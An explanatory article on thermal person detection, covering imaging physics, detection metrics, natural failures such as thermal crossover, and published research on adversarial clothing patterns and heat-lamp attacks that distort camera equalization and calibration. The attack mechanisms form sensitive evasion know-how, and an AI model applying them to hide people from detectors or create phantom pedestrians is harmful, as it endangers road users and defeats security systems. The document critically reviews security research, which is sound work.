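# Thermal sensors that miss people or see false ones: consequences for driving, search and rescue, and security

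## How does a thermal system find a person, and when does it fail without an attacker?

Thermal person detection automatically locates people in images formed from heat. A thermal camera records the long-wave infrared radiation, at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometers, that all objects emit, so it needs no visible light. A person detector, a model trained on example images, then draws boxes around people in the image and gives each box a confidence score. Thermal detection appeals to carmakers, search teams and security firms because it works in darkness, glare and some fog, where an ordinary camera shows little.

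A thermal system can miss a person who is in view (a missed detection) or report a person who isn't there (a false detection). Researchers have deliberately caused both errors with materials worn on the body and with nearby heat sources. These are called adversarial failures. Weather, clothing, background and ordinary hot objects can also cause both errors without an attacker. The rate of these natural failures is the baseline for judging the effect of an attack.

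### Heat, emissivity and contrast

The radiation that leaves a surface depends on its temperature and on its emissivity, the ratio between what the surface emits and what a perfect emitter at the same temperature would emit. Skin, cloth, asphalt and leaves all have emissivities above roughly 0.9 in this band. Polished metal has a far lower one and mostly reflects the heat of whatever surrounds it. For an opaque surface, the camera receives approximately

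L = ε · B(T) + (1 − ε) · B(Tₛ)

where ε is the emissivity, T the temperature of the surface, Tₛ the temperature of the surroundings that it reflects, and B the radiation of a perfect emitter. Brightness in a thermal image is therefore not a simple reading of temperature. *Thermal-Infrared Pedestrian ROI Extraction through Thermal and Motion Information Fusion* points to summer afternoons as the time when these material properties disturb the image most.

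A thermal detector needs contrast to find a person. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines this contrast as ΔT, the temperature difference between a target and its immediate surroundings. Human core temperature stays near 37 °C, but the camera receives radiation from the outermost surface, which on a dressed person is mostly fabric. In an example with invented numbers, a jacket's surface is at 20 °C and the wall behind it is at 8 °C, so ΔT is 12 degrees. If the sun warms the wall to 20 °C, ΔT falls to zero, although the person is as warm as before. If the wall reaches 28 °C, it appears brighter than the jacket, and the person appears as a dark shape.

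### From the lens to the decision

*The Heat is On*, by Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, describes the processing chain in thermal cameras for autonomous vehicles. Ordinary glass blocks long-wave infrared, so the lens is made of germanium or zinc selenide. The lens focuses the radiation onto a microbolometer, a grid of tiny elements that warm slightly and convert the change into an electrical signal.

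The responses of these elements diverge as temperatures change, which leaves a fixed pattern of noise over the picture. Calibration, also called non-uniformity correction, removes the pattern by adjusting the gain and offset of each pixel, and the camera has to repeat it while it runs. Fixed industrial and surveillance cameras often use a mechanical shutter for this. Automotive cameras tend to omit the shutter because closing it would interrupt the image while the vehicle is moving.

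The next step is equalization. Automotive thermal cameras typically record 14 or 16 bits per pixel, which allows about 16,000 or 65,000 values, while the image that goes to the detector usually has 256, so some detail is lost. A common method, plateau equalization, counts how many pixels have each value, clips the highest counts at a limit and redistributes the excess, so that a large uniform area such as a road does not take up most of the gray levels. Strong heat elsewhere in the scene can disrupt both equalization and calibration.

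The detector is usually trained on color photographs first and then on thermal images, which are scarcer. Some vehicles add sensor fusion, in which a network combines features from a visible-light camera and a thermal camera, at an early or middle stage, into one decision. Each camera is meant to compensate for the other's errors. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks on thermal sensing, observes that driving systems often give thermal detections more weight when the visible image is dark at night. The visible-light camera can then do little to correct a thermal error.

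### Counting the errors

A detector discards any box whose confidence score falls below a set threshold. Suppose two people are in view and the detector gives one of them 0.9, the other 0.4, and a warm bollard 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 detects the first person and misses the second. Lowering it to 0.3 recovers the second person but adds the bollard as a false detection. No threshold can detect both people and exclude the bollard, because the bollard scores higher than the second person. A threshold set on one group of recordings may also produce a different rate of false detections on another. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) set theirs to allow 0.1 false detections per frame on one group of thermal drone recordings, and a standard detector then produced 0.14 per frame on recordings they had held back.

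Once the threshold is fixed, three ratios can be calculated from the counts. Recall is the share of people whom the system finds. The miss rate is 1 minus recall. Precision is the share of reported people who are really there. The Federal Highway Administration's *Enhancing Vulnerable Road User Detection and Volumetric Data* (2025) provides unusually complete counts for calculating these ratios. Members of the research team walked or rode over two crosswalks at a test site in Virginia, by day and by night, under roadside thermal sensors that classify heat signatures by size. The totals below for single adults and for groups are sums of the report's counts for each condition.

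| Who crossed | People | Hits | Missed | False | Recall | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adult, day | 36 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 87.1% |
| One adult, night | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Three adults together, day and night | 216 | 102 | 114 | 0 | 47.2% | 52.8% | 100% |
| All conditions, including other road users | 641 | 512 | 129 | 11 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 97.9% |

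In the last row, recall is 512 / 641, or about 80%, which is below the 85% minimum the team had set. Precision is 512 / (512 + 11), or about 98%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, was 0.88 and met its own minimum of 0.85 because the few false detections offset the many missed ones. That trade-off is reasonable for a traffic counter but poor for a system that has to brake.

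Most research papers instead report average precision (AP), which avoids the choice of a threshold. The evaluator sweeps the threshold from high to low, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve, a number between 0 and 1. The mean over all object classes is mAP. A detected box normally counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the box marking the object's true position. For "mAP@50", the overlap must be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. An AP of 0.60 does not mean that the system finds 60% of people, and it does not show how the system performs at the threshold a product will use. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of visible-light detectors for search and rescue, recommends that developers publish recall for each operating condition at the single threshold the aircraft will use in flight, but few of the thermal studies do so.

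Older papers on pedestrian detection usually report the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over a fixed range of false detections per image. By that measure, thermal cameras clearly outperform color cameras at night. *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection in Thermal Images* trained two identical detectors, one on color and one on thermal images, and tested both on the night scenes of KAIST, a Korean driving dataset. The color model had a miss rate of 80.56% and the thermal model 44.88%. Newer detectors do better than these, but a thermal camera can outperform a color camera at night and still miss many people.

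Attack studies mostly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images or trials in which the attack produced the intended error. The definition varies, and interpreting the rate requires knowing its denominator. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), for example, computed the rate over 1,200 images of volunteers in adversarial clothing for each type of weather. Its 78.08% in sunshine corresponds to about 937 images, but not to 937 separate encounters, because pictures of the same few people on the same day resemble one another. An ASR also doesn't show how much the clothing contributed unless the study reports how often the detector missed the same people in ordinary clothes.

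### Where thermal detection is in use

Bhupathiraju and colleagues list Zoox, Nuro and Waymo Via among the autonomous-vehicle companies that have built thermal cameras into their vehicles, and DJI, Skydio and Teledyne among makers of drones that use them for navigation and obstacle avoidance. The list is secondhand, gives no fleet sizes, and does not establish that any of these vehicles will brake for a person whom only the thermal camera has detected. Their own experiments used three commercial cameras with research detectors, not a company's complete driving system.

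The evidence for production cars is weaker than the marketing suggests. Teledyne FLIR OEM, a large camera maker, has built more than one million automotive thermal modules over twenty years, according to its president in FenderBender's *Teledyne FLIR OEM Launches New Thermal Longwave Infared Camera at CES* (2026). That averages about 50,000 a year, while tens of millions of cars are built annually worldwide. He described the modules as parts of driver warning systems, which show the driver a picture or sound an alert. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a different function, in which the vehicle brakes by itself when it predicts a collision. The company also says that its cameras are deployed in fully autonomous vehicles, but the article gives no examples.

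Automotive Testing Technology International reported that an automatic emergency braking system with thermal fusion passed every night test, while an off-the-shelf system did not. The article quotes a vice president of the camera maker, and the thermal system was a demonstration, so the result doesn't show how cars on sale perform. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2025), writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, state that thermal cameras are not widely used in driver assistance. Their simulations suggest that the cameras could significantly improve safety on rural roads if the sensor has enough resolution. Staff of the sensor maker Lynred took part in the work, which makes the statement about limited use more credible than it would be from a skeptic.

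Fixed security cameras are a more established use of thermal imaging. *PDIWS* (2023), which introduced a dataset for intrusion warning systems, describes thermal cameras as increasingly common in them. It also criticizes existing thermal datasets for consisting mostly of pedestrians, who walk upright and have no reason to hide. A detection rate measured on street scenes may therefore be a poor predictor of how well a system detects intruders at a perimeter fence.

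### When the background is as warm as the person

Thermal crossover occurs when a person and the background emit about the same amount of radiation. The contrast between them disappears, then returns with the opposite sign if the background keeps warming. *Human Detection Based on the Generation of a Background Image* reports that people usually look brighter than their surroundings at night and in winter, and darker on hot summer days.

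Published scores can hide the problem. *Automatic Dynamic Range Adjustment for Pedestrian Detection in Thermal (Infrared) Surveillance Videos* reports that its method found 867 of 883 pedestrians, a recall of 98%, with only three false detections. But the method assumes that people are brighter than the background, and the evaluation left out a recording session in which they were darker, so the recall applies to scenes where the assumption was true.

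Two quite different thermal systems become less reliable at about the same air temperature. *Reduced CPU Workload for Human Pose Detection* found that a low-resolution indoor sensor had difficulty telling a body from its surroundings above 32 °C. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles* (2025) measured more than 95% accuracy at short range in moderate weather, but 75 to 80% once the air passed 90 °F (32 °C). Although the second result is for deer, the agreement makes physical sense because human skin is normally a few degrees cooler than the body's core, so air in the low thirties Celsius removes most of the temperature difference between a person and the surroundings.

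The ground can get close to a person's temperature sooner than the air does. In *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018), drones flew over people playing poachers, and an algorithm searched the images for them. Morning flights gave the best results, finding 77%, 81% and 100% of the people. Around solar noon and for several hours afterwards, the ground can be close to a person's temperature. The team kept no detailed weather record and made few flights at each hour, so these figures are much better evidence that morning flights find more people than of how many more they find.

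Two papers give better-controlled numbers, but one tested small aircraft instead of people and the other defined heat loosely. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) labeled its test sequences by type of difficulty. Thermal crossover had the largest effect, raising the detector's error rate from 0.377 to 0.653. *Illumination and Temperature-Aware Multispectral Networks for Edge-Computing-Enabled Pedestrian Detection* (2021) selected dark and hot image pairs from KAIST, where "hot" meant a high sum of pixel values rather than a measured temperature. On these pairs, a basic network with both visible and thermal input had a miss rate of 39.18%.

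Training data also affects whether a detector finds a person. Okuda, Yoshida and Fujino (2024), in *Realtime Multispectral Pedestrian Detection With Visible and Far-Infrared Under Ambient Temperature Changing*, divided their own recordings into hot, intermediate and cold sets. Detectors trained on one set lost accuracy on the others, and training on a mixture gave the best results in every condition. A person who appears dark against a bright wall still has plenty of contrast, so a detector that misses them was probably trained on too few such examples. More data should help in that case, but it can't when the person's radiation matches the wall's.

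The datasets have few images from the hot weather in which detection starts to fail. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *LYNRED Mobility Dataset Multimodal Detection Subset*, set out to capture difficult driving conditions around Grenoble throughout the year, but their warmest images come from a 30 °C day. A robotaxi in a desert city would often drive in hotter weather.

### Clothing, distance and cover

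Heavy clothing insulates the body, so the clothing's outer surface is closer to air temperature. Zhang and colleagues name heavy clothing and warm backgrounds as causes of collapsing contrast. To fix this, they tried giving the detector calibrated temperature differences instead of gray levels. This raised mAP by 0.0221, but random values in the same channel raised it by a further 0.0341, so the gain can hardly have come from the temperature pattern itself.

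The roadside test did not show the expected drop in detection from heavy clothing. The sensors detected a pedestrian in a heavy coat, gloves, scarf and ski cap in 71 of 72 crossings, and an adult in ordinary clothes in 62 of 71. All the misses occurred by day, one in 36 crossings with the heavy clothing and nine with the ordinary clothes. Low daytime contrast alone cannot explain the nine misses, since it should have affected the pedestrian in the coat too. Data collection ran over three months, so the two sets of crossings may have had different weather, and the totals cannot separate its effect from that of clothing. Even so, an ordinary winter coat did not keep these sensors from detecting a pedestrian at crosswalk range.

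Wet clothing should make a person even harder to detect. Evaporating water cools the fabric, sometimes below air temperature, and a soaked jacket can end up close to the temperature of wet ground. The physics is sound, but the roadside test cannot confirm the effect because the Federal Highway Administration collected no data in adverse weather. A foil blanket or a cold body weakens the signal further.

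Distance works through geometry. Arbez and colleagues estimate the height of a person in pixels as

h = (f × H × n) / (D × s)

where f is the focal length, H the person's height, n the number of pixel rows, D the distance and s the height of the sensor. With one of their cameras (f = 14 mm, n = 480, s = 8.16 mm), an adult of 1.75 m at 50 m is 28.8 pixels tall, and a child of 1 m is 16.5. Doubling the distance halves both. More than 35% of the people in their test images are 29 pixels tall or smaller, so this is a common case and not a marginal one. Small size also costs contrast, because a pixel at the edge of a distant body averages the body with the background.

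Detection is worse from a drone. Venkat and Anjali tested a small standard detector, YOLO11n, on HIT-UAV, a public set of 2,898 thermal images taken from high altitude, with 12,312 labeled people. They kept whole blocks of recordings out of training for the test, and the detector found 54.5% of the people in them (95% interval, 49.9% to 58.9%). In an exploratory comparison using a much smaller detector, recall was 32.7% on the dataset's published split, where training and test images come from the same recordings, but 12.3% when the recordings were kept apart. This overlap probably inflates many published scores for thermal detection from drones.

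Leaves, walls and other people block long-wave infrared much as they block light. Groups of three accounted for 114 of the 129 missed detections among the roadside crossings. Most of these were counting errors, in which the sensor registered one or two people instead of three. In pilot trials with three people shoulder to shoulder, however, the sensors registered no one, perhaps because the merged heat signature was larger than the software accepts as a pedestrian. Counting three people as one is a more serious mistake for a perimeter system than for a driving system, which might still brake for the group.

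Under forest canopy, a single thermal image often shows only fragments of a person. Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber used a drone that merged images taken along its flight path to blur out the foliage. According to Venkat and Anjali, the drone found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments, with one false alert on its predefined paths. It flew at about 35 m and 1 m per second, over people who kept still and were warmer than the forest floor, so the result may not hold in other conditions.

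### Hot objects and unfamiliar places

Sun-warmed rock, machinery and building facades can produce warm patches the size of a person. In the deer study, false positives stayed below 2% in moderate weather but rose to between 8 and 12% in the heat, mainly because of rock outcrops beside the road. The study proposes raising the confidence threshold, which would also discard some faint detections of real animals. Ten of the roadside sensors' eleven false detections also came during the day.

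Detection can also fail without an attacker when a camera's signal degrades, and combining visible and thermal cameras does not always prevent this. *TriNetra* (2026), which describes a surveillance system that combines the two, tested blurred and saturated thermal video. In saturated video, values pile up at the end of the scale. A version of the system that relied fully on the thermal stream scored an mAP@50 of 66.7 out of 100 with clean input. With heavily saturated input it scored 14.6, which was worse than the score of about 25 with the thermal stream switched off.

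The largest natural drop in accuracy comes from using a detector in an unfamiliar setting, rather than from heat or hardware faults. Arbez and colleagues trained a version of the same small detector on each of several thermal datasets and tested each version on the others. The version trained on LLVIP, which contains street surveillance scenes from fixed cameras, scored an average precision (AP) for people of 0.96 on that dataset's own test images but 0.11 on FLIR ADAS, which contains images from moving vehicles. Bhupathiraju and colleagues report a smaller fall, about 50% in mean average precision, from their attack on equalization. Because a change of setting can lower accuracy more than an attack does, an attack experiment needs a control that tests the same detector on the same scenes without the worn material or heat source.

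## What have experiments shown about people whose clothing defeats the detector?

Researchers have made thermal detectors miss people by changing how warm different parts of their clothing look. The first such experiment dates from 2021. In several later ones, a research detector missed the wearer in more than three quarters of the images. These rates depend heavily on the confidence threshold, the detector and the distance, and only some of the studies measured how often the same detector missed people in ordinary clothes.

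### How a pattern of heat hides a person

A thermal detector learns from its training images that a person usually appears as a continuous warm torso with a head and limbs. Insulation or a low-emissivity material such as foil makes the part of the body it covers appear dark in the image. Dark areas of a suitable shape break up the torso and its outline, and the detector's confidence score for that person can then fall below the detection threshold.

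Some of the person's heat still shows in the image. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* that people always give off heat, if only by breathing. A guard looking at the same image might therefore still recognize a person, but the experiments tested only detectors.

In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined a detector with Grad-CAM, a method that maps which parts of an image contribute most to a model's output. Normally the torso contributed most. When the person wore cold patches, the response became weak and diffuse but did not move to another object. This fits the idea that the patches interrupt the warm shape the detector relies on, although such maps are only a rough guide to how a model works.

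Patterns that defeat visible-light cameras rely on color and fine texture, which anyone can print on a T-shirt. A thermal image has a single channel and usually a lower resolution, and heat spreads through a material and blurs small details. A pattern meant to defeat a thermal detector therefore needs fairly large areas and has to rely on their shape instead of color and texture.

In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) measured how much physical limits weaken an attack on YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018. A computed pattern with no physical restrictions lowered the detector's average precision (AP) by 74.57% in digital images, but was too fine-grained to build. A pattern made only of the blurred warm spots that small bulbs produce lowered AP by 64.12% in digital images. When the team built that second pattern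 as a real board, AP fell by 34.48%, about half the drop in the digital test.

### What the controls say about accidental failure

People held the bulb board rather than wearing it, but the experiment included a useful control. Several participants walked the same path three times, carrying the bulb board, a blank board of the same size, or nothing. The blank board alone lowered average precision (AP) by 14.91%, more than two fifths of the bulb board's effect. Carrying a large flat object in front of the body can evidently confuse a detector even if the object wasn't designed for that.

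In the 2022 clothing experiment, five volunteers turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 meters from the camera, and the team collected 900 frames for each of four garments. Clothing with a designed pattern of insulation lowered the YOLOv3 detector's average precision by 64.6%. A random pattern of insulation lowered it by 28.3%, a fully insulated garment by 22.8%, and ordinary clothes by 4.0%.

Full insulation removes much of the torso's contrast but leaves the person's outline, and the detector usually still found the person. The random pattern, which also breaks up the torso but isn't adapted to the detector, lowered the detector's performance slightly more. The designed pattern lowered it by about 36 points more than the random one, and that difference is due to the deliberate design.

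The two controls suggest that a person could accidentally become harder to detect, for example by wearing a reflective blanket, body armor or a harness over warm clothing. The experiments did not test these items, and the controls used much better insulation than most people wear. The 4.0% figure is more relevant to everyday clothing, and it agrees with the roadside test in Virginia, where a heavy winter coat did not hide a pedestrian.

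### Newer designs

Four studies from 2026 tried to make such patterns work from more angles, on more people or in more places. The earlier *Infrared Invisible Clothing* had found its garment weakest from the side. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, partly by the same researchers, used 3D models of a body and its clothing to design a garment for all viewing angles. Hu and colleagues developed a universal pattern, which can be used for different people and poses. Yong, Wang and colleagues, in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, used a single patch whose outline comes from a Fourier series, a sum of simple waves that can describe almost any closed curve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues, in *AdvDyn*, built a patch that changes its emissivity electrically, so it can look warmer or colder without changing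 temperature. They also tested fixed foil versions.

The table gives each study's main attack success rate (ASR) in physical tests, and the last column shows what happened without the design.

| Study | Detector and threshold | Distance | Wearers | ASR | Without the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* | YOLOv9, 0.7 | 3–7 m | 8 | 80.11% indoors, 76.85% outdoors | 7.12% and 8.38% missed in ordinary clothes |
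| Hu and colleagues | YOLOv3, 0.5 | 4.8–8.4 m | Not stated | 92.59% | No control garment |
| Yong and colleagues | YOLOv3, 0.5 | 15–45 m | 1 in the walking test | 31% to 100%, depending on distance | Consistent detection of a person standing beside the wearer |
| Chen and colleagues, fixed foil patch | YOLOv5, 0.3 | 2–8 m | Not stated | 94.45% indoors | 1.3% missed |

The evidence is strongest for the 3D-modeled clothing, although its attack success rate is not the highest. The same volunteers wore all the garments at the same positions, and a random pattern caused misses in only 26.53% of images indoors and 23.03% outdoors, so most of the effect must come from the design. The 3D-modeled clothing worked in more than 77% of images at every angle tested. The paper suggests that it works less well above about 30 °C, because the insulated areas then approach body temperature and the pattern fades.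 However, people are generally harder to detect in hot weather, whatever they wear.

The universal pattern's 92.59% success rate looks better but is based on less evidence, since the test used only 232 images. Success fell from 100% at up to 6 meters to 85.29% at 8.4 meters. Weighted by the number of images, the results for each distance average about 95%, so the overall figure evidently comes from a somewhat different count. In digital tests on five datasets, patterns designed for each dataset against the same detector succeeded in 35.66% to 86.21% of cases. A physical test should normally be harder than a digital one, so the higher physical score probably means that the outdoor scenes were easy for the attack.

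Chen and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the background. Their fixed general-purpose patch succeeded in 82.42% of images with vegetation backgrounds but only 52.78% of those with urban backgrounds. A pattern designed for vegetation succeeded in 91.18% of the vegetation images but only 31.03% of the urban ones.

This is a good argument for a patch that can switch patterns, but the switchable device fell short of the figure of up to 91.55% given for dynamic patches in the abstract. With the right pattern selected, the device reached 82.35% against vegetation and 56.25% in urban scenes, almost the same as the fixed general-purpose patch. The device could display only a coarser pattern, which may explain the difference. For now, a person who moves between different backgrounds will probably lose much of the protection of a patterned garment.

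### How the threshold changes the result

In their abstract, Yong and colleagues report a success rate of over 88% at distances beyond 25 meters. That range is more relevant to a car or a perimeter camera than the few meters in the other tests. The rate is for a confidence threshold of 0.5, and the team also published rates at lower thresholds for a person walking toward the camera.

| Distance | ASR at threshold 0.5 | ASR at threshold 0.3 | ASR at threshold 0.1 |
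|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 25–35 m | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15–25 m | 31% | 16% | 4% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the detector still found the wearer about 90% of the time at the longer distances, so the patch had weakened the detector's response without removing it. An operator could recover most of the lost detections by lowering the threshold, but would also get more false ones. A security company that has raised its threshold to stop nuisance alarms is therefore more exposed to this kind of attack than one that tolerates them.

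Yong and colleagues argue that many earlier success rates depend on a lenient threshold. When they re-tested one earlier patch in digital images, its attack success rate fell from about 95% at a threshold of 0.8 to 10% at 0.6. *Physical Adversarial Examples* defends its own threshold of 0.7 as close to normal practice for YOLOv9. In digital tests, its designed pattern also outperformed the random pattern and ordinary clothes at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. This is good evidence that the design works, but the 80% figure can't be applied to a product with a different threshold. Detectors also scale their confidence scores differently, so 0.5 in one model may correspond to 0.7 in another.

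AP can hide the same problem. If a patch lowered every confidence score by the same proportion, AP would not change because the boxes would keep the same ranking, but a system with a fixed threshold might now miss everyone. In the digital tests by Yong and colleagues, the patch lowered YOLOv3's AP only from 1.0 to 0.91, while Faster R-CNN's AP fell to 0.21. They add that earlier papers often ignored low-confidence boxes when calculating AP, which exaggerates the drop. If the 2021 and 2022 experiments did this, the drops they reported are too large, but the comparison with the control items should still hold because the same method applied to both.

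Even with the same patch and threshold, results varied too much between tests for any one rate to serve as a forecast. At 15 to 25 meters, the detector missed the person walking toward the camera in 31% of cases. In a separate test at 20 meters, it missed a moving person in 74% of cases and someone standing still at night in 96%. The rate was 44% when the camera moved, as it normally does on a vehicle.

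The effect of distance varied between designs. The Fourier patch worked better far away, which Yong and colleagues attribute to the detector receiving more detail up close. The universal pattern and the 2022 clothing became less effective with distance, the clothing particularly beyond 7 meters, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The digital tests provide little evidence about distant people. Hu and colleagues, for example, kept only pedestrians more than 120 pixels tall, whereas an adult at 50 meters was about 29 pixels tall with one of the automotive cameras described earlier.

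### Transfer to detectors the designer did not have

Most of the designers had full access to the detector they attacked, so they could calculate how each change to a pattern would affect its score. Hu and colleagues used only the detector's confidence scores, but their method needs many of them. A commercial system that displays only boxes or alarms gives an outsider much less information. The outsider would probably have to design a pattern against a public detector and rely on it also working against the commercial one, which is called transfer.

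A pattern designed to fool one detector usually works less well on others. The 2022 pattern lowered YOLOv3's AP by 87.7% in digital images, but lowered that of three other detectors by only 13.7% to 32.7%. Zhu and colleagues later designed a second pattern against four detectors at once and made it into clothing, which lowered the AP of the same three detectors by 16.2%, 40.4% and 51.9%. Plain insulation lowered YOLOv3's AP by more than 16.2%, so without a test of plain insulation on the detector with the smallest drop, that drop is no evidence that the pattern itself had any effect.

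The detector with the smallest drop was a transformer, a type of model that relates all parts of an image to each other. Hu and colleagues also found transformers harder to defeat. Their pattern, designed for YOLOv3, succeeded in 35% to 63% of cases against six other detectors that analyze an image starting from small neighborhoods, but in only 14% and 26% against two transformers.

Using a transformer-based detector would not be a reliable defense, however. When Hu and colleagues designed patterns against one of the two transformers, their success rate ranged from 23% to 72%, depending on the dataset. In Chen and colleagues' tests on digital images, a transformer missed 49.54% of the people wearing their patch. The most resistant detector was YOLOv8, a newer relative of the original target, which missed 23.95%.

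Designs also perform worse when a team with a competing design tests them. Chen and colleagues applied the 2022 clothing pattern to digital images and measured an attack success rate of 15.78% against YOLOv5. A random patch scored 5.43%, and their own design scored 81.18%. The detector and test conditions differed from the original ones, and researchers presenting a new method have little reason to tune an older one for its best performance. Even so, the earlier result did not carry over easily to another laboratory's setup.

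It is harder to design clothing that defeats both a visible-light camera and a thermal camera. In 2023, Wei, Huang and colleagues designed a patch whose shape was meant to work on both. Its success rate fell to 10% when Yong and colleagues lowered the threshold, and Chen and colleagues measured a rate of 21.32% against YOLOv5. Both re-tests covered only thermal detection.

Yong and colleagues also found that their method works on visible-light images, but they had to compute a new shape for those images, so the result does not show that one garment can defeat both thermal and visible-light cameras. The 3D-modeled clothing looks ordinary in visible light, so a visible-light camera should still detect its wearer by day, though hardly at night.

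### Missed frames and missed people

All these rates count single images, but a driver or guard needs to know whether the system will miss a person for the whole encounter. A sustained miss is a missed detection that lasts long enough to change what the vehicle, searcher or guard does. The share of images in which the system misses a person does not determine how often sustained misses occur.

The chance that a detector misses a person entirely depends on how correlated its misses are from frame to frame. Suppose a hypothetical detector misses a person in 80% of frames, and the person is in view for one second at 30 frames per second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all 30 frames would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. If they were perfectly correlated, because some people or angles always defeat the detector and others never do, the chance would be 80%. Real encounters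 lie somewhere between, since neighboring frames show nearly the same posture, angle and background. A system that raises an alarm after a single detection is also much harder to evade than one that requires several in a row.

The same correlation limits what the 2,000 images per garment in *Physical Adversarial Examples* can show, because they include only eight volunteers. The 2022 and 2026 clothing teams sampled three frames per second from their videos, which could show how long each miss lasted, but the published rates are totals over all the sampled frames. These rates show that clothing can make these research detectors miss a person at close range much more often than usual, but they don't give the probability that a commercial system would miss someone for an entire encounter.

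## How can heat in the scene hide a person or create a false one?

A hot object in a thermal camera's view can make a detector report a person who doesn't exist. It can also hide someone elsewhere in the view who has nothing to do with the attack, whereas patterned clothing hides its wearer. Most of the evidence comes from *The Heat is On*, which Bhupathiraju and colleagues presented at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. They used an inexpensive heat lamp that gives off no visible light to disturb three commercial thermal cameras, the FLIR Boson, the InfiRay T2S and the XK-C130. They measured the effect on three thermal detectors and on two models that combine thermal and visible-light images.

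The errors begin inside the camera, before the image reaches a detector. In the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked*, Sara Rampazzi, who leads the research group, explains that the drone or car receives data that the heat has already distorted. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which detector a vehicle uses. Clothing designed to fool one detector usually worked less well on others, but a person who has almost vanished from the image is hard for any detector to find. The attacker in the study's scenario must know how the camera processes its images, but can learn much of this from public manuals.

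### How one hot object darkens everyone else

Plateau equalization normally limits how many gray levels the most common raw values can take up. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, this adjustment stops when no value in the image is common enough to reach the limit. The camera then spreads the gray levels evenly between the lowest and highest raw values, which is called linear equalization. The brightness of a person becomes

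I_eq = α × (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min) × 255

where I is the person's raw value, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest raw values anywhere in the image, and α is a scaling factor that the team fitted to its measurements.

Suppose, using invented raw values, that α is 0.83, the person's raw value is 7,200, and the rest of the scene ranges from 6,500 to 7,500. The person's brightness is then 0.83 × 700 / 1,000 × 255, or about 148. If a hot object raises the highest value to 14,000, the person's brightness falls to 0.83 × 700 / 7,500 × 255, or about 20, even though the person is as warm as before. If the wall behind has a raw value of 6,800, the difference between person and wall shrinks from about 85 gray levels to 11, and most of the detail that the detector relies on disappears.

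The person's brightness falls by about 87% in this example, close to the 91% drop the team measured in the laboratory when its hottest source was nearest the camera. When that source was farthest away, the drop was 50%. The drop was the same wherever the person stood, as expected from the formula, because the highest and lowest values apply to the whole image.

The study's explanation of why equalization becomes linear is less certain than its measurement. In the standard method, a limit that no value reaches leaves ordinary histogram equalization, which still favors common values, whereas a very low limit brings the result close to linear. FLIR's datasheet for the Boson (2021) lists separate settings for the plateau value, the maximum gain and a "linear percent", but the study discusses only the plateau value. Another setting may have contributed to the compression. Whatever the cause, the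 formula still describes the brightness the team recorded.

If the explanation is right, ordinary scenes often meet the condition for this fault. At one limit within the usual range, 19% of the images in FLIR ADAS, the driving dataset, had no value common enough to reach the limit. The share was 35% in ASL and 61% in LTIR, two other thermal datasets. At a higher limit, the shares rose to 32%, 56% and 70%. These figures don't show how often a detector would miss someone, since linear equalization does little harm unless something in view is much hotter than a person. They may also reflect image size, because the limit is a number of pixels and a small image has fewer of them.

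### How calibration leaves a false shape behind

A thermal camera without a shutter has to estimate its own drift from the scene in front of it. It averages successive images and calculates an offset for each pixel, which it then subtracts. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that a weighted moving average describes this process well:

I_t = ω × I_new + (1 − ω) × I_(t−1)

Here I_new is the latest value, I_(t−1) is the previous average, and ω is the weight of the latest value. If ω were 0.1, for example, a steady source would reach 10% of its full effect after one update, 19% after two and 65% after ten.

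The method works because the scene in front of a moving vehicle keeps changing. A hot object that crosses the view affects each pixel only briefly, so the pixel's average hardly changes. If the object stays in the same part of the image, the algorithm treats its heat as drift and raises the offset there. When the object disappears, the camera keeps subtracting the raised offset until the next calibration, usually a few minutes later. This leaves a dark patch in the shape of the object, which the detector may report as a person if the shape is similar enough.

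By then the vehicle may have driven on, and anyone who inspected the spot would find neither a person nor a heat source. Direct sunlight, tailpipes and motorcycle exhausts can also leave such patches, according to the study, but it didn't measure how often detectors mistake them for people. People often appear darker than their surroundings in hot weather, so a detector trained to find them in those conditions might be more likely to mistake a dark patch for a person, though the study didn't test this either.

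The fault probably matters less for cameras that calibrate with a shutter, as many fixed security cameras do. While the shutter is closed, the camera sees an even surface instead of the scene, so a hot object can't leave its outline in the same way. FLIR sells the Boson with and without a shutter, and the study doesn't identify which version it tested.

### How a lens reflection keeps its shape

Strong infrared radiation can reflect between the surfaces of a lens and form a fainter second image, called a ghost. The same effect occurs in photographs taken toward the sun. In an ordinary camera, the ghost takes the shape of the aperture, often a polygon. The thermal cameras in the study have circular apertures and lenses made of special materials, which preserve the outline of the source. A source with a human outline can therefore produce a ghost of the same shape on the opposite side of the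 image.

Such a ghost is brighter than the background, unlike the dark patch from calibration, and it lasts only while the source is in view. Its brightness depends on the camera. In the slides for their conference talk, Bhupathiraju and colleagues say that only the Boson produced usable ghosts, while those in the T2S and the XK-C130 were too faint for the detectors to report a person.

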